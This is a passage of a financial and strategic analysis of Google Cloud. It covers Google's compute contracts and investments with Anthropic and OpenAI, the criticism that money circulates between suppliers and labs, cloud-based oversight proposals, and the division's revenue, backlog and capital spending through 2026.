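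It was less clear which chips OpenAI would use on Google Cloud. News outlets reported in late June that OpenAI had started renting Google's TPUs to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. OpenAI responded that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale.

In October 2026 new reports said that OpenAI planned to buy Google's TPUs. Neither company appears to have confirmed this since. AIStockWire's ledger of signed contracts, published in mid-November, lists $730.4 billion of commitments by OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and, excluding Anthropic's share, about $138 billion with Amazon. That leaves roughly $42 billion for all other suppliers combined, so there is little room for a very large deal with Google. A smaller or undisclosed contract is possible, but for now the purchase is best treated as a plan.

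### Supplying a competitor

While chips and electricity are scarce, every TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is one that its own lab, Google DeepMind, can't use for Gemini. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that would help them compete, Forlini reported. A supplier can see how much capacity a customer orders and when, which could hint at the timing of the customer's next large training run.

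The contract gives Google good reasons to deliver the capacity even though Gemini competes with Claude. Google earns money from the capacity Anthropic uses, and a serious failure to deliver could release Anthropic from its minimum commitment. Google also profits when businesses choose Claude over Gemini, because it supplies Anthropic with compute and owns shares in the company. There is no public evidence that Google has held back capacity it had promised.

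Even so, the right to leave would be of limited use to a lab with no other supplier. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It would probably face similar prices if Google delivered late. A small delay, or one that Google fixed in time, might hurt Anthropic without giving it grounds to end the agreement.

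Anthropic limits its dependence on any one supplier mainly through software it has built to assign jobs to TPUs, Trainium chips, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs across several clouds. It is also setting up data centres with outside partners under a programme called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to take a growing share of its spending. The programme will reduce its reliance on Google's data centres, but not necessarily on Google's chips, because it leases TPUs through Broadcom.

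### The charge of circular money

Critics of the AI boom object that suppliers are paying for their own sales. A cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on the company's computing services, and the company reports the spending as revenue. If most of the demand came from such investments, it would disappear when the suppliers stopped investing.

The March 2026 agreement between Google and Anthropic shows roughly how much of Anthropic's minimum commitment Google's investment could cover. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030 if it meets certain conditions. The total of $30 billion is about a quarter of the $121.3 billion minimum. Even if Anthropic drew all of it and spent it all with Google, it would need more than $91 billion from other sources. It had drawn none of the $20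 billion by the end of June.

The ceiling may be higher, since Fortune (2026) described a pledge from Google of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also gave $30 billion as the amount that Google could tie to revenue targets. If that is in addition to the first $10 billion, the total from Google would equal a third of the minimum.

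Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Using the option would reduce the later financing by the same amount, so Google would provide the money sooner without increasing the total. Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately alongside the offering, but overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026) did not name the buyers.

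These figures partly support the charge. The first $10 billion would cover about seven months at the contract's average minimum, so it could have paid for much of the early spending. Over the full term, most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, whose willingness to pay doesn't depend on Google. But those investors include Amazon, which also supplies Anthropic and has promised it up to $15 billion more.

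Broadcom's financing is more plainly circular, because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. Broadcom could therefore supply about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in leases on credit, which helps get Google's chips used without Google lending anything.

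### Google's leverage over a lab

Fortune reported that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic in June 2026. At Anthropic's valuation then, the stake was worth about $135 billion, more than the minimum commitment. It gives Google little formal control. The shares carry no votes, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general voting power through a special share. A trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission generally has the right to elect most of the board. An agreement also caps Google's ownership at 14.99%, but Zinner notes that Google can waive the cap, so the lack of votes is a more reliable limit on Google's control.

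The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined an earlier stage of the partnership and decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, so the regulator could not pursue the case as a merger. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff warned in a January 2025 report that investments by Google, Amazon and Microsoft in AI labs could make it harder for the labs to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The Justice Department had asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of a case about internet search, but dropped that demand in March 2025.

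All these reviews came before the 2026 contracts, whose financial terms bind Anthropic more tightly than Google's shareholding does. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, although Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them. Anthropic must make the minimum payments either way. A lab that wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons would still have to pay for the chips, and could lose access to financing just as its income fell. These terms give a lab a financial incentive to sell more, even when it has safety concerns, though nothing suggests that Google designed them for this purpose.

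*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposed that cloud providers help regulators watch large training runs. Providers would verify customers' identities, keep records of heavy use, protect valuable models from theft and, if a regulator required it, cut off customers that broke the rules. Their billing systems already hold much of the information. Providers can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use. One Ironwood pod working at half its peak speed would take about eight weeks to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report to the government.

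The US Commerce Department took a step towards the idea in January 2024, when it proposed that cloud companies identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them. A year later, President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based. As of 2026, the broader scheme still appears to be a proposal.

Contracts like Anthropic's would also make it harder for cloud providers to carry out a duty to monitor AI training. When a lab divides its work among several clouds and its own leased machines, each provider sees only part of that work, so regulators would have to combine their records. Google would also be monitoring its own competitors. To verify a rival's training run, it would need much the same records that Anthropic fears a supplier could exploit, so any such duty would need strict limits on who inside Google could see them.

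## Revenue, backlog and capital spending since 2022

Google Cloud made its first quarterly profit in early 2023, on revenue of $7.5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue had quadrupled to $30.7 billion and operating profit was $11.1 billion. That quarter, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion. A cloud provider can earn strong profits and still run short of cash because it pays for capacity long before its customers do.

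### From a signed contract to a profit

Suppose a lab agrees to pay Google at least $10 billion over five years. Google records no revenue when the lab signs, but it adds the $10 billion to its backlog, the total value of services that customers have contracted for and Google has not yet delivered. If Google then spends $3 billion on servers, that amount counts as capital spending immediately but doesn't reduce profit until the servers are in use.

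Once the capacity opens, the lab uses $2 billion of it a year. Google records that amount as revenue and subtracts it from the backlog. It also records the cost of the servers as depreciation, at $500 million a year for six years. If electricity, staff and other running costs are another $500 million a year, Google reports an annual profit of $1 billion. In cash, it spends $3 billion up front and then takes in $1.5 billion a year after running costs, so it recovers its money in two years. These numbers are invented, but the payback time is close to the "less than two years" that Kurian claims for Google's AI servers. A supplier that signs many such contracts at once will spend heavily on new machines before it has recovered the cost of the earlier ones.

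Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. That extra use becomes revenue without appearing in the backlog.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

The table shows Alphabet's published results. The backlog figures for 2023 and 2024 cover all of Alphabet, but most of that backlog is Google Cloud's.

| Period | Cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Cloud operating income | Backlog at end of period | Alphabet capex |
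|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $33.1 billion | 26% | $1.7 billion | $74 billion | $32.3 billion |
| 2024 | $43.2 billion | 31% | $6.1 billion | $93 billion | $52.5 billion |
| 2025 | $58.7 billion | 36% | $13.9 billion | $240 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $6.6 billion | $462 billion | $35.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | – | $514 billion | – |
| Q3 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | $561 billion | $51.4 billion |

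Google Cloud's first profit, $191 million in the first quarter of 2023, may have come from an accounting change. That January, Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers again, from four years to six, and expected this to reduce depreciation across the company by about $3.4 billion that year, or an average of $850 million a quarter. Google Cloud would have made a loss without the change if it received more than about 22% of that reduction.

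The later profits are much too large for that explanation to account for them. Operating income was 32.9% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% a year earlier. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, attributed much of the improvement to revenue growth and the rest to more efficient operations. The operating margin reached 36.2% in the third quarter.

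The backlog jumped before revenue did. In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was $15.2 billion, up 34%, and the backlog was $155 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. The backlog then tripled in six months, while revenue growth accelerated most in the two quarters after that.

Since March 2026 revenue has grown faster than the backlog. The March backlog equalled 23 quarters of revenue at that quarter's rate, and the September backlog equalled 18. Customers were still signing new commitments, and in the third quarter the backlog rose by $47 billion even as Google delivered on existing contracts. If all of the quarter's $30.7 billion in revenue came out of the backlog, customers signed about $78 billion of new commitments. Some revenue never passes through the backlog, so the actual total was probably between $47 billion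 and $78 billion.

*谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) reported that Google expects to turn more than half of its $561 billion backlog into revenue within 24 months. That is at least $280 billion, or an average of at least $35 billion a quarter. These contracts could therefore keep revenue slightly above its present level for two years if Google delivers on time. For revenue to double again, customers would have to sign new contracts or use far more than they have committed to.

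### Office software, Gemini and shared costs

Alphabet still doesn't publish separate revenue for GCP and Workspace. Ashkenazi said only that GCP was growing at a rate "much higher" than the division as a whole. The division also includes Wiz, a security company that Google finished buying in March 2026, so some of this year's growth came from the acquisition.

Google Cloud also earns AI revenue from sources other than renting out chips. In the first quarter, the largest contributor to growth was "AI solutions", which includes paid use of Google's Gemini models. Revenue from products built on Google's generative models grew nearly 800% in a year, though Alphabet did not give the amount. AI infrastructure, a separate category that covers rented TPUs and GPUs, also contributed to growth. Business from Anthropic and other labs therefore explains only part of the division's results.

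Google Cloud's margin looks better because Alphabet records the cost of developing general AI models such as Gemini centrally and doesn't charge it to the division. Google Cloud still gets the revenue when a business pays to use Gemini. Alphabet divides the cost of shared data centres among its divisions according to how much each one uses.

Alphabet's capex figure covers the whole company too. The $51.4 billion spent in the third quarter also pays for machines that run search, YouTube and the Gemini app, and that train new models. Dividing Alphabet's capex by Google Cloud's revenue would therefore overstate the cost of serving outside customers.

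### Whether Google Cloud has become a hardware vendor

When Google rents out a TPU, it records revenue as the customer uses the chip. When it sells a TPU system, it records the revenue around the time it ships the system. A system that could bring in $200 million a year in rent for five years might instead sell for $600 million, all recorded in a single quarter. Google also records the cost of building the system at the time of the sale, and that cost doesn't count as capex. Hardware sales can therefore make a quarter look unusually strong without adding to the steady income that investors expect from a cloud business.

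Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's growth rate rose from 34% to 82% and that of Nvidia's data centre business rose from 66% to 92%, narrowing the gap between them. The venture capitalist Tunguz compared the two after the July results, when the question came up of whether Google Cloud was turning into a hardware company. Hardware sales can explain little of the 82%, because Google had only just made its first deliveries of TPU systems by the end of June. The similar growth rates are better evidence that both companies were meeting the same demand for AI computing.

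Kurian told investors in October that TPU systems had been "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the third quarter, but that GCP accounted for the "vast majority" of revenue, Haranas reported. Kurian said growth without the systems was "very, very strong" but did not give a number.

The missing number matters because a fairly small amount of hardware could account for the acceleration. If revenue had grown by 82% again in the third quarter, it would have reached $27.6 billion. About $3 billion in TPU system sales would therefore explain the entire rise in the growth rate from 82% to 103%, yet make up only a tenth of revenue, which is consistent with everything Kurian said. His answer shows that Google Cloud is still mainly a cloud business, but not that the cloud business itself was growing faster.

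Hardware sales will probably distort the figures more in 2027. In April Ashkenazi said that Google would record only a small percentage of the revenue from its TPU hardware agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, and that the amounts would vary from quarter to quarter. One large contract, with Crux AI, Google's venture with Blackstone, is worth $16.8 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), or about 3% of Alphabet's total backlog of $567.7 billion. Some of Google's hardware sales are therefore to a company that it helped to create and in which it owns a minority stake.

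### How much depends on Anthropic

Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion averages $16.5 billion a year, about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue of $122.8 billion. This comparison is rough because the payments may vary from year to year and Anthropic may use more than the minimum.

Anthropic's share of the backlog is larger. Its full minimum commitment would be about 22% of the $561 billion. The share in September was probably a little lower, because Anthropic had already used some of the capacity and its minimum may have been smaller then. The unconfirmed $200 billion from earlier press reports would raise the share to 36%. Alphabet doesn't break down the backlog by customer, but OpenAI and other labs also buy from Google, so labs as a group probably account for more than a fifth of it.

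The timing also suggests that Anthropic contributed to the backlog's growth. Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March 2026, and the backlog rose by $222 billion in the quarter that ended that month. If the agreement's original minimum was close to the present one, Anthropic accounted for about half of the increase. Ashkenazi attributed the rise to demand for AI products for businesses and to the inclusion of TPU hardware sales, but did not name any customers.

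Losing Anthropic would hurt profit more than revenue. Anthropic's minimum payments average $4.1 billion a quarter, more than a third of the division's operating income in the third quarter. If the payments stopped, Google would save some electricity, but depreciation on the servers would continue, so much of the $4.1 billion would come out of profit until Google found another customer. Finding one should be fairly easy while chips are scarce, but much harder if demand for AI falls generally.

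### Google's place in the market

Google Cloud is still third, but much closer to its rivals than it was in 2018. 王 put Microsoft Azure's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about $33.2 billion, up 48%. Google Cloud's revenue was 8% lower but growing more than twice as fast. Azure's quarterly lead shrank from roughly $7 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. If both kept growing at their recent pace, Google Cloud would pass Azure on these figures by the end of 2026.

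The comparison understates Azure's lead, though, because Google's figure includes Workspace and the Azure figure excludes Microsoft's office software. If Workspace brought in $3 billion a quarter, for example, Azure's lead would be $5.5 billion with Workspace excluded. Google's total also includes sales of TPU systems, so one large shipment could put Google ahead for a single quarter.

Amazon is further ahead. AWS had revenue of $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, more than Google Cloud had a year later. Even if AWS grew no faster than its 2025 rate of 20%, its revenue would have reached about $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud would then be about three-quarters of its size, up from less than a quarter in 2018.

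Synergy Research Group put Google's share of the cloud market at 13% in the third quarter of 2025, against 29% for Amazon and 20% for Microsoft. Google's cloud revenue has doubled since then, so its share has almost certainly risen. By Tunguz's count, the four largest cloud providers had more than $2 trillion of contracted demand after the second quarter, of which Google's $514 billion was about a quarter.

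### The cost of expanding

Alphabet's shares rose more than 6% in April after the first-quarter results, Capital Brief reported, and a JP Morgan analyst asked whether the planned capital spending would be enough to serve the backlog. By October the concern was how Alphabet would pay for the spending. The shares fell nearly 12% the day after the third-quarter results, although Google Cloud had just reported its fastest growth ever.

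In October 2025 Alphabet expected to make $91 billion to $93 billion in capital expenditures that year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In April 2026 it forecast $180 billion to $190 billion for that year, and by October it had raised the forecast to $195 billion to $205 billion. Ashkenazi has promised a significant increase in 2027 but has not given a figure. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, put the expected amount at $300 billion.

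Alphabet's operations no longer generate enough cash to cover its capital spending. They generated $174.4 billion in the year to March 2026, less than the capex planned for 2026. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter to minus $5.9 billion in the second and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Part of the third-quarter shortfall may be unrelated to AI, since that quarter's filing records a $5.2 billion payment of a European fine over Android. To help finance the expansion, Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway.

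Google Cloud was only one reason for the October fall, and may not have been the main one. Search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected. Gerut reported that David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients the cloud business had done its job and "the problem is everything else". Net income also fell, but largely because Alphabet's shareholdings lost $8.7 billion in value after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating income, which excludes those gains and losses, rose 30%.

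Management has answered worries about spending by saying that customers want more than Google can supply. Pichai said in April that cloud revenue "would have been higher" if Google had been able to meet demand, and in July that the company was still "supply constrained". Revenue grew rapidly as new capacity opened, which supports this. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, likewise thought that Alphabet's difficulty was paying for the expansion rather than finding customers.

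A shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2030, however, and the costs will last at least that long. About 65% of third-quarter capex, or $33 billion, went on servers and network equipment. Spread over six years, those purchases will add about $1.4 billion to Alphabet's expenses every quarter. Alphabet has also promised to buy $924.4 billion of chips, electricity and other supplies in the coming years, Rijo reported, and has signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. Those purchases serve the whole company, but they are far larger than the backlog. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it could have to pay if the tenants can't.
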